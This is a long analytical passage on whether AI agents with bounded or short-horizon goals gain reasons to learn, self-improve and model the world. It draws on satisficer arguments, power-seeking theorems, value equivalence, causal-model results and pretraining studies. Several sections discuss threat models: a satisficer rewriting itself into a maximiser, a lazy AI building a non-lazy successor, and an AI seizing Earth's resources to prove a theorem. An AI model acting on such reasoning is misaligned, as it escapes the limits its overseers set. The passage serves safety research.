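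Armstrong's argument assumes that the agent can rewrite itself easily, that other agents do not penalise maximisers, and that the threshold is separate from the agent's values. His satisficer values every additional clip, but stops trying once it expects enough of them. Some readers objected that a true satisficer would not value the additional clips at all, so Sally would gain nothing by holding out for a tenth. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. Bostrom's argument then applies, because the agent can always become more certain that it has its nine clips, and so may keep checking for ever. If the designer instead puts the limit in the decision rule, the agent has no objection to removing it.

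However, a satisficer can have no objection to rewriting itself without having a reason to do it. If making the clips and checking them once already meets the threshold, the satisficer has no reason under its rule to prefer rewriting itself, and its choice will depend on how it breaks ties, which the definition leaves open. Sally does have a reason to change, because she would otherwise fall short, though she could avoid changing by choosing a whole plan in advance ("refuse the first prize") and keeping to it. Armstrong's argument therefore gives a satisficer a positive reason to improve itself mainly when its present abilities are not good enough for the task.

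*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorems about power from agents that choose the best plan to many other kinds, including a satisficer that picks at random from all the plans above its threshold. The results require only that the agent is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its utility function can redirect it from one outcome to another.

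Settling for a good enough outcome may not make an agent less likely to gain control over its surroundings. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome as it is, and two others only by first gaining more control. Two of the three outcomes are good enough, and each pair is equally likely to be the acceptable one. If the agent picks at random between the acceptable outcomes, it has a two in three chance of gaining control. If it picks the one that takes less effort, and gaining control takes effort, the chance falls to one in three. But if only one outcome is good enough, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance is two in three under either rule, because the agent has no choice to make. Like the earlier theorems, this result is about power, and it does not show that a satisficer with an acceptable plan would benefit from knowing more.

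One could also penalise effort directly. *Laziness in AI*, a forum post, suggests penalising an AI for the energy it uses or for the computation it does when planning. In the paperclip example, this would restore the agent's reason to stop after two checks. A penalty on planning is particularly relevant here because it directly discourages thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such laziness would last. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind and hand over all the work. A lazy AI, they argue, would be just as willing to build an AI that was not lazy, or to "cure" its own laziness. The designer could count the helper's effort as the agent's own, but would then have to specify which later effort in the world the agent had caused. Arbital acknowledges a related weakness in agents that accept a fixed chance of failure.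 An agent required to fill a cauldron with 95% probability may still flood the workshop, because flooding also meets that requirement. A limit on the main goal also does not restrain a component of the AI that tries to maximize its memory efficiency.

A developer might try to train away the excess effort by penalising an AI whenever it works harder than a problem requires. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the supplement, predicts that this would produce only "something like a surface patch" in an AI capable of, for example, curing cancer. It argues that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it only a little while building nothing that pushes harder. If this is right, a lasting satisficer will be hard to build, but one that developers did manage to build could still have good reason to stop learning.

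### Finite problems that are hard

An agent with a bounded goal can have reason to learn without any endless checking, as the agent with one theorem to prove did. Suppose that, with its present knowledge, this agent has a 0.1% chance of finding the proof on any given day. If it first spends a year learning new methods, during which it has no chance of success, its daily chance afterwards will be 1%. With *D* days in total, the chance of failure is

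0.999^*D* without the year of study, and 0.99^(*D* − 365) with it.

The study is worthwhile if the agent has at least 406 days. If the agent has three years, the study raises its chance of success from about 67% to 99.9%. The agent then has as strong a reason to study as many agents with open-ended goals do.

The classic example, often attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is an AI that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that the argument contains an "astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined it would need when he was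 a student. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

So a single question can reward knowledge of a whole field and the invention of new methods within it, but it is less clear whether it rewards knowledge of anything else. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that shows in more detail what an AI looks for. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent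 a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known solutions and reviewed one another's work. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of the relevant points known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. It then downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found the result before.

Everything in that account concerns mathematics or checking it, as one would expect if only the truth of the theorem mattered, since facts about ports or elections have no bearing on that. But finding a proof also takes computers, electricity and time, and those needs give Minsky's AI a reason to learn about the world beyond number theory. Claude had much less reason to do so, because Anthropic provided the computers and Sumner kept the work going. The attempt is therefore good evidence that a hard problem can reward deep knowledge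 of one field, but weak evidence about an agent that has to secure its own resources.

Claude also does not seem to have pursued every available increase in its chance of success. Sumner had to prompt it to continue after the first 650 ideas, and most of his later messages were encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic reports that Claude at first doubted that it could make progress, so it may have judged that further effort was not worthwhile.

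Even a narrow problem might give an agent reason to improve its general reasoning. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), warns that increasing one's cognitive abilities is "instrumentally convergent in all sorts of places", and that abilities in a particular domain can often be derived from more general ones. Mowshowitz records his similar response to the Riemann proof, that the methods behind it should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, an agent that wants to prove one theorem could have reason to become a much better thinker, but this would not give it reason to acquire a detailed model of the whole world. For example, practising on proofs could make an agent better at searching for shipping routes without teaching it where any ports are.

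To check the finished proof, the Lean community had to examine more than the mathematics, much as the paperclip agent has to examine more than its clips. Torres describes four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed in advance: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, and whether the proof relies on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks each step. The last two concern the instruments used to check the proof. The community certified the proof a day after its release, which suggests that near-certainty can require quite limited knowledge when good tests already exist.

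### Deadlines and fast thinking

Speed can make a short deadline long enough for learning, as it could for the post sorter. In the proof example, an agent with a month should not spend a year on study. If it worked a thousand times faster, the year of study would take less than nine hours and would be worthwhile with any deadline more than ten hours away. A task due tomorrow would then give it as much reason to learn new methods as a task due in almost three years gives the slower agent.

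Differences in speed of this order now exist. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate a 166-page paper by OpenAI into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The comparison is also between hours of labour and elapsed hours, and some of the difference may come from running many processes at once, but only elapsed time matters to an agent with a deadline.

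Even a myopic agent could have reason to do the equivalent of years of human study in a subject like mathematics, which needs no experiments, if it could finish before taking its single action.

Speed makes much less difference when the task is easy. Suppose the paperclip agent has time for three checks before its deadline, giving it a 99.99% chance of success. If it worked a thousand times faster, it could make 3,000 checks, but the extra 2,997 could raise that chance by at most 0.01 percentage points. An agent with a week to find the proof has only about a 0.7% chance. At a thousand times the speed, it could do the year of study and more than 6,000 days' worth of searching, and would almost certainly succeed.

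## The view that variety of goals matters more than their length

On this view, an agent needs an accurate and complete world model because of the range of things it has to do. A single task needs only a partial model, however long it takes. For example, an agent proving a theorem does not need to know where the ports are, but it would if it also had to ship the printed proof to Lima.

Suppose one courier takes a parcel to the same house every day for ten years, and another takes a parcel to a different house every day for a month. The first makes more than 3,600 deliveries but only needs to know one route very well, while the second makes about 30 and needs a map of the town. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds the same contrast in the term "world model", explaining that a model has to capture only what its purpose requires and that "world" adds the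 ambition of being useful across many tasks and environments.

### Models that are wrong but good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. An agent that plans usually relies on a value function, which gives each state a number for how well the agent can expect to do from there. To judge a policy, the agent repeatedly calculates

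new value of state *s* = E[ *r* + γ *v*(*s*′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and *v*(*s*′) is the value of the next state. The average is over the actions the policy might take and the next states the model predicts. Two models are "value equivalent" for a set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same answer with both models for every policy and function in the set. An agent that will only ever use policies and functions in the set does equally well with either model, even if one of them is wrong.

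For example, a van that takes the coast road arrives early with probability 0.2, on time with probability 0.5 and late with probability 0.3. It carries bread, which is worth 10 if early, 8 if on time and nothing if late, so the trip is worth 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 on average. A model that gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 also yields 6. An agent that only delivers bread will therefore value the trip correctly with this model, even though the model wrongly implies that the van is never on time. If the agent must also deliver a piano to someone who is home only at the agreed hour, the model puts the chance of success at 0 instead of 0.5. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, only two of them can vary freely, so a model that gives both the correct average value for the bread and the correct chance of delivering the piano must have all three probabilities right.

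The same count works for larger models. With 20 states, each action in each state has 20 transition probabilities, of which 19 are free. Matching one value function fixes one weighted sum of them, so determining them all takes 19 independent functions, meaning that none can be made by adding multiples of the others and a constant. With five actions, there are 100 pairs of state and action, and the whole model has 1,900 free numbers. One value function fixes at most 100 of these, and only if the agent considers enough policies to cover every action. With a single policy, it fixes only one average per state, or 20 numbers. Grimm and colleagues show that *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions fix 20 × *m* × *k* numbers. Adding policies or functions can never enlarge the set of adequate models, and with enough of both, only the true model is left.

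The count can overstate how much variety is necessary. If an action is certain to lead to the single most valuable state, a model must predict that state with certainty to get the action's value right, so one function is enough to determine the model's prediction for that action.

A single task also has many value functions, one for each policy the agent might follow. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a long task with many policies to compare does not in general require a complete model. The paper requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy for one fixed reward. When every possible policy is included, more than one model usually still meets this requirement, and each of these models leads the agent to an optimal policy. The models can differ in anything that has no effect on reward, such as the background of an image.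 If the vans change colour at random and colour affects nothing else, a model can have them change colour in any pattern.

The agents in this proof count rewards arbitrarily far into the future, so a long horizon alone does not make a complete model necessary. But it can make more of the world relevant. For example, flaking paint on a van does not affect today's delivery, but it may let the van rust through within five years.

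The principle also fits some successful systems, such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper limit on the model's errors about value. Such training rewards a model for supporting good play, even if the model would be useless for anything else.

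### Preparing for one task or for any task

A similar contrast applies to the information from which an agent builds its model. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if one could produce the second by adding noise to the first. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives a new and more general proof.

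QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a numerical example that can be applied to sorting post. Half the letters are for Leeds and half for York. A good camera identifies a letter's city correctly with probability 0.6, reports "unclear" with probability 0.3 and names the wrong city with probability 0.1. A cheap camera names a city by coin toss whenever the good one would report "unclear", so it is right with probability 0.75. Nobody can recover the good camera's reports from the cheap one's, because the coin toss hides which letters were unclear.

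If the sorter has to put every letter in one of two bags, it gets 75% right with either camera. Suppose it can also pass a letter to a clerk, which counts as 0.6 of a correctly sorted letter. With the good camera, it passes the unclear 30% of letters to the clerk and scores 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78 per letter. With the cheap camera, it has a 75% chance of sorting each letter correctly, so it never uses the clerk and still scores 0.75. In this example, the good camera's extra information improves the score only when the sorter has the third option.

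Many pairs of sources are not related in this way, so each source is better for some decision problem. An agent with one known task can compare the two on that task and ignore the worse one, but an agent that does not know what it will have to decide cannot say which it should prefer.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the mathematician John Wentworth uses the same idea to repair a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". He objects that their proof establishes much less than the title. It shows that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then responded to that. Even a device that only passes on its input can satisfy this condition.

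In Wentworth's version, the agent receives information in two stages. It stores a summary of the first stage, learns in the second which of many "games" it has to play, and acts on the summary and the new information. It must play every game optimally while storing as little as possible. If the games are varied enough, the summary has to preserve exactly the probabilities that the agent should assign to the possible states of the system, given what it saw in the first stage. "Varied enough" means that for any two different sets of probabilities, the best play differs in some game.

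Suppose the sorter reads 1,000 letters in the morning, each equally likely to be for any of 20 towns, and has to answer one question about them in the afternoon. If it knows it will be asked where letter 412 is going, it needs to store about 4.3 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If it knows it will be asked how many letters are for Leeds, 10 bits are enough. If it could be asked where any one of the letters is going, it needs to store about 4,300 bits. It still answers only one question, and answering takes no longer, so the variety of tasks that might arise is enough to make the larger memory necessary.

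Wentworth's theorem is about what information an agent should keep, so it gives the sorter a reason to remember the addresses it has read but no reason to read more. The theorem also assumes that the agent performs perfectly. A sorter that could tolerate a few wrong answers could forget some of the addresses.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the assumption of perfect play and requires agents only to do well on average across a family of bets, such as whether a certain action in a certain state will lead to a certain result more than *k* times in *n* attempts. If the bets cover every state, action and result, a good agent must have an approximate model of every transition probability. Families of tasks that divide into separate blocks favour separate parts inside the agent. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish between things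 that its goals never test. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also depends on success across a variety of tasks. But Nayebi's guarantee gets tighter as the number of attempts increases, so length still affects how accurate the model must be.

Preparing for any task also takes more data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies an agent that explores first and finds out what it is supposed to want afterwards. Its data has to be good enough for any number of goals, with no further exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a lower bound on the amount of data, which grows in proportion to

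*S*²*A* ÷ ε²

for *S* states, *A* actions and a permitted shortfall of ε. Doubling the number of states quadruples this bound, just as it roughly quadruples the number of transition probabilities.

Length seems to matter little by comparison. Wang (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proves that the data an agent needs for a single task can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon. But this result assumes that the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, however long the task, whereas the investment argument for learning depended on long tasks offering more total reward. The result is good evidence that long tasks are not much harder to learn, but it does not settle whether agents have more to gain from learning them well.

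### Partial models in practice

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that predict the results of only some actions. An "affordance" is an action that will do what the agent intends in its current situation. For example, a robot can pick up a block when its hand is beside it, but not from across the room. The paper proves that an agent that reliably completes long sequences of such actions must have an accurate model of their results. The maximum error the proof allows shrinks roughly with the square root of the sequence's length. The theorem does not require the agent to know anything about other actions. The range of actions therefore determines how much of the world the model must cover, while the length of the sequences again affects its accuracy.

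A partial model can make planning much faster. If an agent has 20 possible actions and only one sequence of six will succeed, it needs 20⁶, or 64 million, random attempts on average. If its model includes only the five relevant actions, it needs 5⁶, or 15,625. But the agent will never find the sequence if it includes an action the model leaves out. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore have the agent occasionally try the omitted actions. An agent with more varied tasks will need those actions more often.

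The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, using a language model to predict the result of each move. One version of the search could consider any move, while the other considered only moves that the language model judged possible, using hints such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. Each search could run four simulations, and results were averaged over four runs. With three blocks, the unrestricted version never completed the task within the ten-step limit. The restricted version took five steps on average, or two when given a correct list of possible moves. With seven blocks, the restricted version earned an average reward of 0.21 and the unrestricted one −0.84, though results varied widely between runs. The experiment shows that ignoring irrelevant possibilities helps, but because both versions used the same language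 model to make predictions, it doesn't show that an agent could have managed with less knowledge.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, go further and remove the prediction of events. They work with AI agents that solve machine-learning problems by writing many programs, running them and keeping the best. A single run can take hours, so some agents save time by asking a language model to reason about how two programs would run and which would do better. Lee and colleagues instead trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the one that scored higher when run. ForeCritic reads the task and both programs and gives only the probability that each would score higher.

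On 12,438 new pairs from the same 26 tasks, ForeCritic chose the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and between 53% and 62% for general-purpose language models. On the 501 pairs in which it had seen neither program before, it was right 71.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues also added ForeCritic to three existing agents, which then finished between 4.4 and 7.5 times faster. Their average scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of the original, although each agent attempted each task only once.

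One explanation of the result uses Blackwell's theorem. A prediction of how a program will run is computed from the code and the task description, so it adds no information about which program is better beyond what they already contain. At best, an agent that makes the prediction first will choose as well as the best method that skips it.

An agent can also choose worse when its model has to predict irrelevant outputs. Suppose the better of two programs succeeds with probability 0.8 and the worse with probability 0.3. Each also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no outputs, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse. A simple model has just one number for each program, which must describe both success and the irrelevant outputs. The numbers that best fit the whole record are about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, so an agent using this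 model always picks the worse program. If the model were fitted to success alone, the agent would always pick the better one. A model with enough capacity to treat the outputs separately would also avoid the problem.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of predicting less. ForeCritic was trained on thousands of real results and the general-purpose models were not, so the training could account for much of the gap. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same 5,000 pairs to predict the whole run, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they would have liked to compare training signals on equal terms. The result does show that a system can become good at one kind of decision without representing the events that determine the right choice. However, ForeCritic could not help an agent that also needed to predict how much memory a program would use.

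### One task in a changing world

The main objection to this view is that a narrow task can suddenly require knowledge from far outside it. For example, the courier who knows one route perfectly needs to know other roads when a bridge closes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a formal version of this objection in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent has one goal and makes one decision, but must decide well under a very large set of changed conditions. It knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions first.

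A simple example shows how this forces the agent to have a model. Each morning, an agent sends a van by either the coast road or the hill road. The coast road is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it has flooded, while the hill road is always worth 0.6. It rains on 30% of days. The coast road stays open on 90% of dry days and 20% of rainy ones, or 69% of days overall. An agent that cannot see the weather should therefore always choose the coast road, and it can follow that rule without knowing that rain exists.

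Now suppose that it rains on a proportion *q* of days, and that on all other days a barrier keeps the road open. The coast road is worth

0.2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.8*q*

which is more than 0.6 only if *q* is below 0.5. An agent that chooses correctly for every *q* must switch roads at exactly that point. Anyone who sees it switch there can work out that the road stays open on 20% of rainy days, so the agent's policy must contain that fact in some form. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal structure behind the goal. For almost all problems of this type, they can recover every variable that influences success, directly or indirectly, and how those variables affect one another. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, they recover an approximate model.

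Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess them without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The result is a serious problem for the claim that variety of goals is what matters. A causal model of this kind is enough to choose well for any other goal that depends on the same variables. So a single narrow goal may require as much knowledge as a wide range of goals would, if the world can change in enough ways.

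The theorem covers only the variables that influence success. A sorter whose results depend on ink, lighting and street names would need to understand those, but not the tides. The changes must also be extremely varied, because the proof uses interventions on every variable in the environment and every mixture of those interventions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to need only part of the model. They also assume that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, though they think this mainly simplifies the proof.

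An agent that can learn through practice has less need to prepare. If there is a 10% chance that it will soon start raining every day, knowing in advance how rain affects the coast road gains the agent 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04 on average for each day it would otherwise have kept using that road. But it would probably have changed roads after a few floods anyway, so the knowledge helps only for those few days. Preparation is worth much more if the first mistake is disastrous or if feedback is slow, as it may be for the doctor.

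The view is therefore more convincing as a claim about the variety of situations in which an agent has to succeed, whether that variety comes from its goals or its surroundings. On this version, length still matters, because a longer task usually exposes an agent to more changes. An agent that runs the postal service for a century will have to deliver to many towns that didn't exist when it started, while the agent that only sorts today's post will not.

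## The view that training supplies the knowledge whatever the goal

The agents in the examples so far had to acquire their own knowledge or do without it. But most AI agents now run on language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone gives them a task. A language model that sorts today's post can read an address in Georgian script even if the depot has never handled a Georgian letter. So in practice it may matter little what a limited goal gives an agent reason to learn, because its developers will already have supplied the knowledge.

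### Who pays for the learning

The investment argument helps to explain why developers would do this. In the earlier example, a test subtracts 0.5 from an agent's total reward but gains it 0.08 per round, so an agent with a one-round task should decline the test. Now suppose a developer expects to run a million such agents, all facing the same two options. If it runs the test once and builds the result into every copy, it can expect to gain 80,000 and lose 0.5, so the test is worthwhile over the developer's longer horizon.

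A language model agent has no control over what it is trained on. Its developers choose the material, and they have reason to prefer breadth because they don't know what customers will ask for, and because even a fact that helps with only one task in a million will help about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

This reasoning works only for knowledge that many copies can share, such as knowledge of Georgian script. It doesn't apply to knowledge of the road that closed this morning or the bag that hangs third from the left.

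### A short objective with a vast subject

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model goes through text made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, including "chocolate". If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

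loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

A token contributes 0.69 to this average if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

Each prediction in pretraining is a very short task, but together the predictions cover almost everything people write about. A model needs arithmetic to predict well what follows "The train leaves York at 9:14 and takes 25 minutes, so it reaches Leeds at", and it needs medical knowledge to predict well what follows a list of symptoms and the words "the diagnosis was". The argument from variety therefore implies that pretraining rewards broad knowledge.

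Learning even an obscure fact can reduce a model's training loss. Suppose a fact matters for one token in a million, and knowing it raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.9. That knowledge reduces the loss on that token by 4.5, but the average loss by only 0.0000045. An agent with a single task would have little reason to study the fact for such a small gain. But in a training text of ten trillion tokens, the fact would come up ten million times, and training could strengthen the knowledge each time. A model has limited capacity, so it will still fail to learn facts that are rare enough.

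Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most of what AI systems can do comes from this process. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the many other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training (which includes reinforcement learning) lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to a task.

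### How short-sighted next-token prediction is

Pretraining is short-sighted in the sense that a model cannot lower its loss by making a worse prediction now to steer the text towards something easier to predict. The text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change it.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network in which the computation at each token can use the results of computations at earlier tokens. If a computation at the tenth word would improve a prediction at the fiftieth, training can strengthen that computation, even if it doesn't help predict the eleventh.

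Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied how much of this preparation takes place. They distinguished two explanations for why earlier computations help later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something irrelevant to the current prediction because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the computations that most help the current prediction also happen to help later ones. To tell these apart, they trained some models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens could not influence what the models learned to compute at earlier ones.

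They first used an artificial task in which the right answer was usually the current number but sometimes the sum of ten values, each calculated from one of the previous ten numbers. Small models with ordinary training learned to calculate each value as its number arrived, even when there was a 90% chance that they would never need it. Their error was below 0.1. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

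Preparation mattered much less in ordinary text. A version of GPT-2, a small language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what small models did, but found that pre-caching became more important in larger ones. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

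Later work suggests that how much models prepare for later tokens depends on the material. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on artificial grammars computed mainly what they needed for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths computed more about tokens further ahead. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a larger gap than Wu and colleagues had found, but the models learned simple syntax about equally well either way.

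Rofin and colleagues identified another way for a model to learn things that don't help it predict the next token. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in the text, so a computation that training strengthens because it is useful in one place will also run in places where it is useless. They studied a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model kept track of even the squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next, though less well than the others. They traced the tracking of these squares to both pre-caching and shared parameters.

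They also examined Gemma 2, a much larger language model from Google, and found that the features most useful for forecasting the next few tokens tended not to be the pre-cached ones. They consider this strong evidence that such forecasts come from breadcrumbs. The finding is compatible with the large gap on children's stories, because a model can prepare information that helps later without forecasting what the text will say. Similarly, a reader can note a character's name on page one and find it useful on page ten without having predicted anything on that page.

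Next-token prediction is therefore an imperfect example of a myopic task that produces broad knowledge, because training gives some credit for computations that help only later. But the myopic version of GPT-2, trained without that credit, still learned most of what the ordinary version did, which suggests that variety can produce much of this knowledge without a long horizon.

### How fast the supply is growing

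In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the probability a model typically gives to the right token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

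Researchers disagree about how to interpret the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the recent pace may partly reflect catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and notes that the set of test code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Anthropic has since released its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time.

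A low loss on code may be a fair indicator of a model's broader knowledge, though it does not prove that the model knows much about ports or elections. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied how loss relates to general capability in models whose parameters anyone can download, and got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of pretraining data.

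The same data show that stored knowledge is only part of what makes a system capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same loss, capability has risen 52% as fast as among the best open models overall.

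These findings complicate the view, because a model may absorb a fact years before any version of it can use that fact to solve a problem. They do not refute the view, since reinforcement learning is also training and also takes place before a user assigns the task.

### The pressure to build agents

Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems that do more than predict. In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reliance on "tool" AIs, which only give information or advice and leave people to act on it, would not last. An agent does not have to wait for a person to approve each step, so a company that uses agents will tend to outperform one that uses tools.

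He also argues that an agent can apply its ability to choose actions to its own learning and thinking. It can decide which examples to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think and when to consult a database. It should therefore become better even at prediction and analysis, the tasks people wanted a tool for.

Suppose a sorter has to find where the postcode changes on a street of 1,024 houses. If it can choose which house to look up, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs ten lookups. If it has to learn from whatever letters arrive, and each is equally likely to be for any house, it must wait for letters to both of the houses next to the boundary, which takes about 1,500 letters on average.

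Some evidence suggests that the choice of training data makes a large difference to language models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of text collections and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. People and their software assembled those collections, so the experiment shows that choosing good data is valuable but not that an agent would choose better.

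Customers want systems that can finish long pieces of work, as Carlsmith expected. METR measures progress in this by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode from January, the METR researcher David Rein discusses what such a figure means, using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the figure doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year. METR had earlier estimated a doubling every seven months. Extrapolating the faster rate from 4 hours and 50 minutes for another year gives about 48 hours, more than a normal working week. However, METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*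 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as well as improving rapidly.

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, not how far into the future its goal extends. A model that can complete a week of work may have a bounded goal that ends with the week. Still, an agent in the middle of a long task has many decisions left that new knowledge could improve, so the demand for long tasks puts agents in situations where they have more reason to learn.

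Gwern's argument is therefore in some tension with the claim that training makes an agent's own reasons to learn unimportant. If agents gain so much from choosing what to learn, then training has not supplied everything useful in advance, and developers have an incentive to build systems that find the rest.

### Having knowledge and seeking it

A language model straight from pretraining has a great deal of knowledge but may have little tendency to seek more. During pretraining, it could not request a different text, run an experiment or pay for an answer, so it was never directly rewarded for deciding to seek information. It can imitate inquiry, because people often write about looking things up, but a low pretraining loss does not show that it will look anything up when given a task.

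Stored knowledge can even weaken an agent's reason to learn. In the earlier example, the known option yielded 0.6 per round and the untried option was equally likely to yield anything between 0 and 1. Suppose training has already taught the agent that the untried option yields between 0.5 and 0.9, with all values equally likely. The agent should now take the untried option without a test, for an average of 0.7. A test would help only if the option yields less than 0.6, which has a probability of 0.25. The agent would then gain 0.05 on average by switching to the known option, so the test is worth 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per round instead of 0.08. If the test still subtracts 0.5 from the total, the agent needs more than 40 rounds to justify it, compared with more than 6.25 for an agent without this knowledge.

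But training can also make learning easier. If the well-informed agent knows how to run the test with a tenth of the effort, so that it subtracts only 0.05, the test is worth running when there are more than four rounds. Broad knowledge may also alert an agent to things it should check. A sorter has no reason to look for a street's new name unless it knows that streets can be renamed. General knowledge can therefore make an agent either more or less inclined to investigate its particular situation.

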